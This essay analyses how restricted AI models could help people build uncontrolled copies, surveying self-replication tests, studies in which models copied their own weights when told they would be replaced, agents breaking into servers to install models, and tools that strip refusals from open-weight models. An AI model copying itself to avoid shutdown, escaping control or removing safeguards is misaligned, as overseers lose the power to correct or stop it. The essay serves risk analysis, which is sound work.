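# Unauthorised proliferation: AI models that help people build uncontrolled copies of themselves

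## The threat model: a restricted model helps someone build an unrestricted one

Unauthorised proliferation happens when a restricted AI model helps someone reproduce its abilities in a system that the model's developer does not control. People can use a restricted model only through its developer's service, which is how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models. The company keeps the model on machines it controls, trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. If the model is also good at explaining how to build AI systems, a customer may be able to build one with much of the same power but without the supervision.

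In a hypothetical case, a man who writes simple programs for a living but has never trained an AI model wants an assistant that will help him run frauds. The restricted model he pays for refuses, so he stops mentioning fraud. Over some weeks he asks it how to clean up a large collection of text, why his code keeps crashing, what hardware to rent and why the system he is training has begun to repeat itself. Students and engineers ask the same questions for legitimate reasons, and the model answers them well. He ends up with a system on a rented machine that refuses nothing, and the company behind the first model cannot see it or switch it off. Whether anyone could do this in practice, and how capable the resulting system would be, are empirical questions, and the answers depend a good deal on how the system is built.

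### Weights, training and safeguards

These models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. Once training stops, the weights are for most purposes the model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model and keep adjusting it.

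Training has two stages, which differ greatly in cost. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and other material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one, with a moderate amount of computing and a lot of human labour. This stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A developer can also use a stronger model's answers as the training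 examples, which researchers call distillation.

The expensive stage of training comes first, and most of what makes a model refuse requests comes from the cheaper stage that follows. Someone who gets hold of finished weights therefore already has the result of the expensive stage and only has to redo part of the cheaper one.

Outsiders have more access to some models than to others. Developers keep some models for their own use and offer others to customers through an app or an API, which lets customers' own software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that anyone can download. A few developers also publish the training code and data.

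Safeguards also divide into those in the model's weights and those in the service around it. To build safeguards into the weights, the developer may remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or train it to resist known tricks for getting round those refusals. In the service, filters check inputs and outputs, staff and software look for suspicious accounts, and the company decides who may have an account. Attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models fairly often, though less often than before. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine avoids the service's safeguards and can try to train away the ones in the weights.

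### Four claims

Stated as an argument, the threat model consists of four claims, and all of them have to hold together:

1. The restricted model can supply what the person lacks.

2. The system that comes out is powerful enough to matter.

3. That system does not carry the original's restrictions.

4. Without the help it would not have existed as soon, or as cheaply.

A person trying to build an unrestricted model may lack knowledge, data, money or hardware, and a chat model can help with only some of these. It can explain, write code, diagnose faults and, since its answers are text, produce training data, but it cannot supply chips. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing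 power as well as technical skill. They expect the misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A good assistant reduces the skill a person needs but not the hardware. The model need not do the whole job, though, because the risk depends on what it and the person can do together. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a user can sometimes supply a missing capability himself, or get it from other people or other AI systems.

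The literature has mostly set a high threshold for "powerful enough to matter". Shevlane and colleagues define an extreme risk as something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or social and political disruption on a similar scale. A home-made fraud assistant would hurt people but fall far short of that threshold, as would nearly anything a beginner could train from scratch, given the cost of pre-training. But a beginner can instead start from an open-weight model, whose developer has already paid for pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

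The loss of restrictions is easier to accept, for the reasons already given. People do manage to trick restricted models into answering, but they still have a reason to want an uncontrolled copy (a system of comparable ability that the original developer cannot monitor, restrict or switch off). When they trick a restricted model, they are still using the company's service, so the company can read what they type, close their accounts and fix the weakness they found. An uncontrolled copy has none of these drawbacks. The better developers get at preventing tricks, the more a determined person gains from having a copy instead.

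The argument is weakest on whether the restricted model's help saves the person time or money. If the programmer could have downloaded a public model from which someone else had already removed the refusals, weeks of tutoring changed nothing. This is a real possibility, because a single modification can put a compromised model in the hands of many users, as Tse and colleagues note. The model's help should therefore be compared with the best the person could have done without it, using search engines, textbooks, public code and public models. Debates about open release use a similar test called marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A known weakness of this test is that several small increases, each acceptable when compared with the one before, can add up to a large one. A series of slightly more helpful assistants could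 have the same effect.

The threat model requires both that the restricted model's help makes a difference and that the resulting system is powerful, and these requirements are in tension. If a system is easy to build, something like it is probably public already, so the help adds little. Help could matter much more with a system that is hard to build, but the obstacles are then likely to include hardware, which advice can't provide. The threat model therefore depends on cases in between, where a person could afford the hardware and mainly lacks skill or good training data.

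### Where the idea comes from

Parts of this argument have been in print since 2023, though not under this name. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers ought to test for. One of them, "AI development", describes a model that "could build new AI systems from scratch, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities" and that is skilled at "adapting other, existing models to increase their performance on tasks relevant to extreme risks". The last sentence of the entry is closest to the subject of this section. It describes a model that, as an assistant, makes people much more productive at building "dual use" AI capabilities, meaning ones that serve both good and harmful ends.

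That description covers the model's help and the power of the resulting system, but not whether the system is controlled. A laboratory that used a model to build a closely guarded biology system in half the time would fit it better than the fraudster does. The entry also got little early testing. The same list has a separate item for self-proliferation, in which a model spreads and sustains itself without a human accomplice. ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude for that before their wider release. The other early work that the paper describes concerned cyber operations, buying chemicals and manipulating people.

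*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why governments might find advanced models hard to regulate, one of which it calls the proliferation problem. The most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one cost vastly less, so far more people could afford to misuse such a model than to make one. They might get its abilities through open release, theft, or reproduction, which the paper defines as another actor producing a model that performs at least as well. The group wrote that new results were commonly reproduced or improved on within one or two years.

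Anderljung and colleagues give several examples of proliferation, but warn that these are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or even beneficial. A public equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about two years to appear. The weights of Meta's LLaMa, which Meta had offered only to researchers who applied, were on several public websites within about a week.

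In most of these cases, people published the original model, leaked it or built a rival without its help. With Alpaca, they used a restricted model's output to build the imitation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMa on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models, at a cost of less than $600. The attempt does not by itself count as a reproduction in the paper's strict sense, and the example includes no measurement of how close Alpaca came to ChatGPT.

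One paper describes a model that helps people build AI, and the other describes abilities that get beyond anyone's control. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) does not combine the two, though it would be a natural place to do so. Holden Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He proposes six "tripwires", which are capabilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections in place before going further. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns research and development on AI itself.

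This tripwire is the closest of the six in subject, but it sets a far higher bar. A model reaches it by doing all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or by otherwise dramatically speeding up progress compared with 2022 to 2024. A model that coaches a beginner through fine-tuning would fall far short of that. Karnofsky is worried about a feedback loop in which the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of extra researchers improve AI faster than anyone can prepare for the results. He also considers abilities spreading to outsiders, but through theft. A state-backed programme that starts far behind could steal the weights of such a model and quickly catch up.

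The most similar tripwire is the one for basic chemical and biological weapons. It concerns a model that can advise someone with a college education, moderate time and money, and no relevant expertise as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of success. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky gave illustrative figures of perhaps $50,000, six months, and a better than one in ten chance of success. If the weapon is replaced with an AI system without restrictions, this is very nearly the threat model described here.

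He calls his list a sketch and gives no reason for leaving it out, but his criteria suggest one. A tripwire should come with a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one over $10 billion. An uncontrolled copy does harm only through weapons, cyberattacks and the like, which already have tripwires. This is a fair point but probably not a sufficient one, because the protections he has in mind apply to a particular model. They consist largely of preventing users from getting dangerous help from it and thieves from taking its weights. If the model can help somebody make a second one with the same dangerous ability, those protections can stay intact and still fail to prevent the harm. Whether refusals could solve this problem depends on whether the help looks harmful when the person asks for it.

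### What a developer can take back

A company that finds a fault in a restricted model can repair it for every customer at once or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Although the company can publish a corrected version, nobody has to adopt it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. The irreversibility also crosses borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) presents the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

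Open release can still be the right choice. It lets outside researchers examine a model directly, lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines and lets people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Before publishing weights, a developer can also test the model, show it to auditors and decide not to release it. An uncontrolled copy that a customer builds in private gets no such review, because the only developer with any duty to test it does not know it exists.

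The developer may also find out too late. Suppose it works out in June what the programmer was doing in March. It can close his account and train its model to be warier of people like him. That will hamper the next person who tries this, but the programmer's own system no longer needs the model's help. The cloud company may shut down his rented machine if somebody tells it to, but by then he may have copied the weights to another machine.

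## What counts as an uncontrolled copy

When the programmer moves his system to a second machine, he makes a copy in the ordinary sense, with the same weights. His system counts as a copy of the restricted model in a looser sense if it can do roughly the same things and that model helped him build it, even though the two share no weights and may differ in size and design. To distinguish this case from similar ones, one can ask what was reproduced, which controls the developer has lost, who started the process and who did the work.

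### What is reproduced

A person can reproduce a model's weights, its abilities or just its manner. Copying the weights also copies the abilities and manner. But a system with quite different weights can match the model's abilities, and one with far weaker abilities can still imitate its manner.

Researchers who study whether AI systems can copy themselves tend to use a strict standard. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an AI system creating, on a device it has access to, a running and separate copy of itself with the same functionality. The paper requires the same functionality because such a copy could copy itself again, which a less capable system might not be able to do. For unauthorised proliferation, comparable abilities are enough, because a fraud assistant can hurt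 people whether or not it could build another one.

The looser standard is harder to apply. A system might match the restricted model at writing fraudulent emails but be useless at chemistry, so anyone who calls the two comparable has to specify at which tasks. Since the concern is severe harm, performance on dangerous tasks matters more than an average score.

The comparison also needs a date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models in Britain, cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, and adds that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability has historically fallen quickly. Someone who spends a year building a system could therefore match the model that helped him but still be behind the models anyone can download by then, in which case his uncontrolled copy would add very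 little danger.

Origin is also harder to prove when two models have similar scores rather than identical weights. Identical weights almost certainly mean that one model was copied from the other, but models with similar scores may be unrelated, so an investigator would need separate evidence that the restricted model helped.

Reproducing a model's manner in another model is not enough to make an uncontrolled copy. Suppose a chatbot takes on a character during a long conversation and urges the user to paste a description of that character into another company's model. If the user does so, the character's name, tone and perhaps its urging will reappear there, but the abilities will be those of the second model, and the second company's filters and monitoring will still apply. Text that spreads in this way can still do damage. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air,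 Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration by Cohen and colleagues of a malicious prompt that passes from one AI application to the next like a computer worm. However, the prompt spreads only instructions, and every application that receives them already had its own model.

### Which controls are lost

A developer's control over a model depends on the model's refusals, on monitoring and on the power to withdraw it, and the developer can lose some of these while keeping others. Someone who tricks a restricted model into answering has got past only the refusals. An open-weight model that someone downloads and leaves unaltered still refuses the same requests, but the developer can't monitor or withdraw that copy.

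The power to withdraw matters most of the three, because a company that keeps it can still repair the other two. Any refusals left in a downloaded model give little protection, because basic techniques can remove them cheaply, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

Pan and colleagues show why the number of running copies is a poor guide to control. They tested AI agents, which combine a language model with a program that lets it run commands and work through a long task. If the model is OpenAI's o1, the agent's program can copy itself to another machine, but both programs still send requests to OpenAI's server, so both stop if OpenAI switches it off. The researchers therefore mainly chose models whose weights they could hold themselves.

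A copy is "uncontrolled" if it is outside the original developer's control, even if somebody else controls it. For example, a rival company could use a restricted model's help to build a comparable one and offer it through its own monitored service. The definition includes that system because the original developer cannot restrict it or switch it off. It is much less dangerous to the public than the same system running on a fraudster's rented machine.

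### Who starts it, and who does the work

A person starts unauthorised proliferation, whereas an AI can self-proliferate without human help. In the 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described self-proliferation as an AI maintaining its own infrastructure and acquiring enough resources to keep many instances of itself running.

Someone could give an agent a single instruction to spread and do no further work. Air and colleagues treat this deliberate release of AI worms as a threat distinct from an agent that spreads on its own initiative. They also separate propensity (whether a system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it succeeds when it tries), and their experiments measured only capability.

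There is some evidence that models will try to copy themselves in certain situations. Air and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of machines and came under operational pressure. Pan and colleagues recorded cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, reports work by Potter and colleagues in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion.

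The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two sets of findings are compatible if "spontaneously" means "in ordinary use". In the experiments, researchers gave the models both a reason to copy themselves and the means to do it. The results show that some models will act on such an opportunity in a laboratory, but not how often one would arise elsewhere.

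A model can do more or less of the work, and Phuong described a way to measure its share. When the model fails a task, a human helper picks the best of several next steps it proposes, and the researchers calculate how many bits of information the helper had to supply. Choosing one of eight equally likely options supplies three bits. A model that needs no bits could do the task alone, and one that needs only a few could do it with an unskilled accomplice. Google DeepMind devised this measure to forecast when models would manage without people, but in unauthorised proliferation a model that still needs a little help is already the concern.

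### Theft, open release and authorised successors

The same four questions separate unauthorised proliferation from the other ways in which a model or its abilities can spread.

| | What is reproduced | Original developer's control | Who starts it | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised proliferation | Comparable abilities | Lost | A person outside the company | That person and the restricted model |
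| Self-proliferation | Usually the weights | Lost | The model | The model |
| Weight theft | The weights | Lost | A thief | The thief |
| Open release | The weights | Given up | The developer | The developer |
| Authorised successor | Comparable or greater abilities | Kept | The developer | The developer's staff and the model |

These categories can overlap. A thief does not normally need the model's help, but one who used a restricted model to break into its developer's network would be committing both theft and unauthorised proliferation. Theft is the more serious loss for the developer because the thief gets an exact copy. Security around the weights can prevent theft, but it does not stop a customer who only asks the model questions.

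Downloading an openly released model is not unauthorised proliferation, because the developer consented to the release and the person downloading it needed no help from a restricted model. Unauthorised proliferation begins if a restricted model later helps that person adapt the open-weight model to a level comparable to the restricted model's own.

An authorised successor is the case most similar to an uncontrolled copy, because the model's contribution can be exactly the same. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (June 2026) covered company data suggesting that leading models had accelerated coding, debugging and research. An engineer at Anthropic who asks Claude why a training run has gone wrong may get the same answer as the programmer with his rented machine. But Anthropic will hold the new weights, test the model and decide who may use it. A test that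 measured only how well a model helps people build AI would give both cases the same score.

Agents also make authorised copies during ordinary work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to keep a service balanced across several machines, and making extra copies may be a sensible way to do this. The concern in that test is that the agent might ignore resource limits or instructions not to spread.

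One legal proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would use a register to separate authorised copies from the rest. Every agent created by another agent would have to be registered when it was created, and a responsible person or company could be liable for whatever an unregistered agent did. Registered agents could also be required to report any unregistered agent they met. The register would suit companies whose agents multiply in the course of business, but it would do little about the programmer, who built his system himself and would have every reason not to register it.

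### What tests of self-proliferation have found

Developers and governments have tested self-proliferation for longer than they have tested the kind of help the programmer received. Google DeepMind's tests in 2024 broke self-proliferation into smaller tasks. Some were about money, and in Phuong's examples the model had to build a product that people would pay for, or edit a podcast so that a celebrity seemed to ask for donations. Others were about machines, and a comparison by Pan and colleagues lists gaining access to Google's cloud service, starting a rented server there and installing Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with a simple agent program.

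The system on the server was therefore not a copy of Gemini, the model Google DeepMind was testing. Pan and colleagues object that a small model of this kind could not go on to replicate itself. They say Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 1.0 could do only a few of the key tasks. Phuong called self-proliferation "perhaps one of the less likely threat models" and said passing the tests would not yet justify radical action.

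Scores on such tasks then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench has 20 tests, which cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a model on that computing power, and keeping access to it. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access.

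The institute considers models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tests are simplified, and a real attempt would require many steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Even moderate failure rates compound over many steps. An attempt with four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, would succeed about 13% of the time.

Later experiments tested more of the sequence at once. Pan and colleagues gave 32 agents, each built on a different model, ten attempts each to make a working copy of themselves, and 11 succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in 70% of attempts. An agent whose model had about 14 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in 30%. However, the researchers had supplied the login details and a machine to move to, so the agents did not have to earn money, break in or hide.

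Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, removed one of those conveniences in 2026 by requiring their agents to break into a server before installing a working model on it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. In a separate demonstration, the same model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread in a chain across three further machines in three countries. No one intervened after the first instruction.

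The restricted models in the study improved sharply from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%, but the 33% figure is the relevant one for a copy without refusals.

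None of these restricted models copied itself. The agents could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. Claude Opus 4.6 was very good at setting up a system outside anyone's supervision, but that system had Qwen's abilities, so it was not an uncontrolled copy of Claude by the standard of comparable abilities. The result shows that a restricted model can do the technical work of setting up an uncontrolled copy if a person already has suitable weights.

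The targets were also easy, since each server had a single deliberate weakness and no further defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted from The Guardian in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, likened such environments to "soft jelly". He still thought it was probably the first time a model had broken into a new server to copy itself there. Size is a further obstacle for large models. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers it infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest, to replicate itself, because of the resources it would need.

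Small models avoid part of this problem. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether AI models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic expects small models to manage it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that such a system could not be shut off from any central point. That would be a serious loss of control, but the copies would have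 only a small model's abilities, well below those that companies restrict.

A review published the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It considers only two studies, the one by Pan and colleagues and the original RepliBench paper, both from 2025. The experiments by Air and colleagues partly address its criticism that no one had combined the steps, but they don't show whether an agent could also cover its costs and avoid detection, which the review lists among the realistic obstacles.

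The largest companies have made self-proliferation less central to their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, later downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

### Ajax and GLM-5.2

Ajax is a useful test of the definition because its maker, Felix Kjellberg (the YouTuber known as PewDiePie), set out to build a less restricted assistant and used a restricted model along the way. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and removed its refusals. Ajax is meant to search the web and handle email and calendars on a home computer.

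Kjellberg also wanted to "distill just a little bit" from an OpenAI model. He says OpenAI banned him, reinstated him, and banned him again after he went back for what he called seed data. An email he shows in his video gives distillation as the reason for one of the bans. The Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* notes that this is his own account, not an official explanation from OpenAI.

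Some evidence supports one of the threat model's four claims, that the restricted model supplied something he lacked. He used it to produce training data, and he seems to have had trouble finding data elsewhere, since he asked fans to donate some and says nobody did. But as of 2 October 2026, Ajax had no final model card (the document in which developers describe how they built and tested a model), public benchmarks or download, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's output went into it or what difference that made.

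Ajax is very unlikely to be powerful enough to pose an extreme risk. Kjellberg defends small models by arguing that basic tasks do not need a giant one, and no published evidence shows that his model is nearly as capable as the one he was learning from.

It escapes OpenAI's restrictions, because OpenAI could not monitor or switch off a model on somebody's home computer. But the refusals he removed were Alibaba's, and he could remove them because Alibaba had published the weights. He says he kept a limit on content that would harm oneself or others, but it is unclear how well it works.

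The claim that the help saved time or money is the weakest. Without OpenAI, Kjellberg would still have had Qwen3.5-9B and the public tool he used to remove its refusals, which are enough to make an unrestricted assistant of the same size. OpenAI's output may have made Ajax better at its daily tasks, but nobody has measured by how much. Ajax is therefore outside OpenAI's control but, on present evidence, not a copy of OpenAI's model. Kjellberg's account suggests that OpenAI can detect this kind of use, since it caught him twice, apparently to his surprise.

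GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released openly in June 2026, is clearly powerful, but it is uncertain whether restricted models helped to build it. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes its agentic abilities as rivalling those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of those two models. The claim is unproven, and Z.AI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

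If Graphistry is right, Z.AI's open release was also unauthorised proliferation from the point of view of OpenAI and Anthropic, on a far larger scale than a hobbyist could manage. Otherwise, GLM-5.2 is an independent rival and falls outside the definition, although a criminal could do just as much with it. Even proof of distillation would not show how much time it saved Z.AI.

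## Removing the restrictions from models that are already public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its refusals, as Felix Kjellberg did with Ajax. For the programmer, this is the obvious alternative to weeks of tutoring from a restricted model, so the value of that tutoring depends heavily on how easy the removal is and how well it works.

### Why refusals come off

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but leaves in place most of what it learned in pre-training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies that suggest this. In one, a common post-training method left a model's capacity for toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it. Another estimated that about 3% of a model's weights were critical to safety, and that these were separate from the weights that made the model useful.

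Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing. They can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, a technique practitioners call abliteration. It relies on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in 13 chat models, a single pattern in the numbers the model computes while processing text largely controlled whether it refused. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the refusals mostly stopped and most other behaviour stayed the same.

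Customers who can only fine-tune a restricted model through an API may also be able to weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a tiny set of examples sent through OpenAI's fine-tuning service could undermine a model's safety training. Even harmless examples sometimes weakened it. But the altered model stayed on OpenAI's machines, so it was not an uncontrolled copy.

### From a research project to a free tool

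In 2023, removing refusals from a large model took some expertise and a little money. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta on a single GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models. They spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the altered model refused 0.6%. It did about as well as the original on two tests of general ability. The team kept the new weights, the training data and the exact method private to prevent misuse.

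By 2026, free software had automated the method, so people no longer needed to know it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprint of a Financial Times investigation from May 2026, describes how the Financial Times used one such tool on Meta's Llama 3.3. Removing the restrictions took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss.

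The two results are not directly comparable, because Lermen and colleagues measured how often their model refused and whether it had lost ability, while the newspaper reported how long the work took and some sample answers. The clearest change is that journalists can now do work that was earlier done by AI researchers.

The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and neither is the number of users, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, puts the total number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024.

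Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now remove a model's restrictions. That is plausible for small models but not for large ones. According to Lermen and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of GPU memory even when heavily compressed, which no laptop at that price has. The strongest open-weight models are many times larger. Someone could remove the refusals from a small model at home but would have to rent machines to use one of the strongest.

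People run altered models privately, so there is little good evidence of what they do with them. WXXI News reports that a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, someone wanted to use AI for scam calls, and another user recommended Weidmann's tool. Legitimate users include security researchers and police forces that simulate attacks. Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

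### Whether newer models resist better

Developers have had several years to respond, and some users of these tools believe that recent models are harder to alter. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. He applied the same removal methods to both, with the same number of attempts, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each altered model still refused.

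The newer releases did not consistently resist the edit better than their predecessors. After edits using methods based on the finding by Arditi and colleagues, their refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. With a newer type of method, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one of these differences, for the OLMo family, was clearly larger than the variation Young would expect from repeating the same procedure. For Google's Gemma, the apparent improvement came from a single set of requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets.

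Young ran the newer type of method only once per model and used an automatic judge to decide what counted as a refusal. Nobody had checked that judge against human ratings of altered models. He also gave every method a fixed budget, so someone who kept trying for longer might remove restrictions that survived his test. The study is therefore better evidence against the claim that models are generally becoming more resistant than it is for the claim that any particular model is weak.

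Researchers have built defences designed to withstand this kind of tampering, with mixed results. In one experiment that Young reviews, a defence cut the success rate of an attack on a small Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. In another, directly editing the weights of models defended against harmful fine-tuning still worked between 79% and 98% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with no defence. A defence against one method can therefore do little to stop another, and attackers can choose which method to use.

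Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising approach, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. OpenAI did this with its open-weight GPT-OSS models. The approach suits biology better than hacking, since a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned in The Irish Times that models trained this way could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using them maliciously.

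### What else changes in the altered model

People who distribute these models often say that the edit removes only refusals. In July 2026, Fafuła tested that claim in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* with a task unrelated to refusals. He gave a Gemma model, a Qwen model and altered versions of each a fixed set of analysts' notes on 60 companies listed in Warsaw, and asked whether each share would rise or fall in the coming week. He repeated this for 18 weeks and collected 21,600 decisions.

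The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of the edit. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Both altered models also used fewer words of doubt when Fafuła instructed them to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence rose clearly in Qwen but fell very slightly in Gemma.

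None of the models had any skill at the task. Fafuła chose weekly share prices because their movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between the models would show a change in inclination rather than ability. His evidence covers one task, in Polish, and altered models from a single maker, so it may not apply to abliteration in general. If it does, an altered model makes slightly different decisions from the original, and its user cannot easily tell how they differ.

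For the threat model, it matters more that removing a model's refusals adds no ability. In one study that Young cites, the edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, altered coding models complied with requests to insert security flaws into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

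### What a restricted model adds

A restricted model could help someone remove another model's restrictions by explaining the method, writing the code or, if it is an agent, doing the whole job. One person reported online in 2026 that a coding agent had readily helped to remove an open-weight model's refusals on rented machines, after being given a research justification that the person considered weak. The account is unverified and includes no measure of how well the altered model worked. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of how often restricted models agree to such requests or how much time their help saves.

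Even if AI models always agreed to help, the uplift, meaning the improvement over the best alternative a person already has, would be small. People can already remove the restrictions in minutes with a free tool, or download a model that someone else has altered. An agent might still save a beginner some trouble with an unusual model on which the standard tool works badly. It could also set the model up on a server, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for Air and colleagues. A moderately skilled person could manage without this help.

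The restricted model could help the programmer more after he has removed the refusals from his own model. The altered model may write poor scam scripts or lose track of a long task, and tools that remove refusals won't fix those problems. He would need to improve its abilities, which requires suitable training data and some understanding of how to use it.

### Why bother with a copy?

The strongest objection to the threat model is that people don't need a restricted model's help, because they can download a public model and easily remove its restrictions. This costs nothing beyond the hardware, and the result is likely to work better than anything a beginner could train. If public models are nearly as good as restricted ones, preventing people from building uncontrolled copies with a restricted model's help would hardly reduce the danger.

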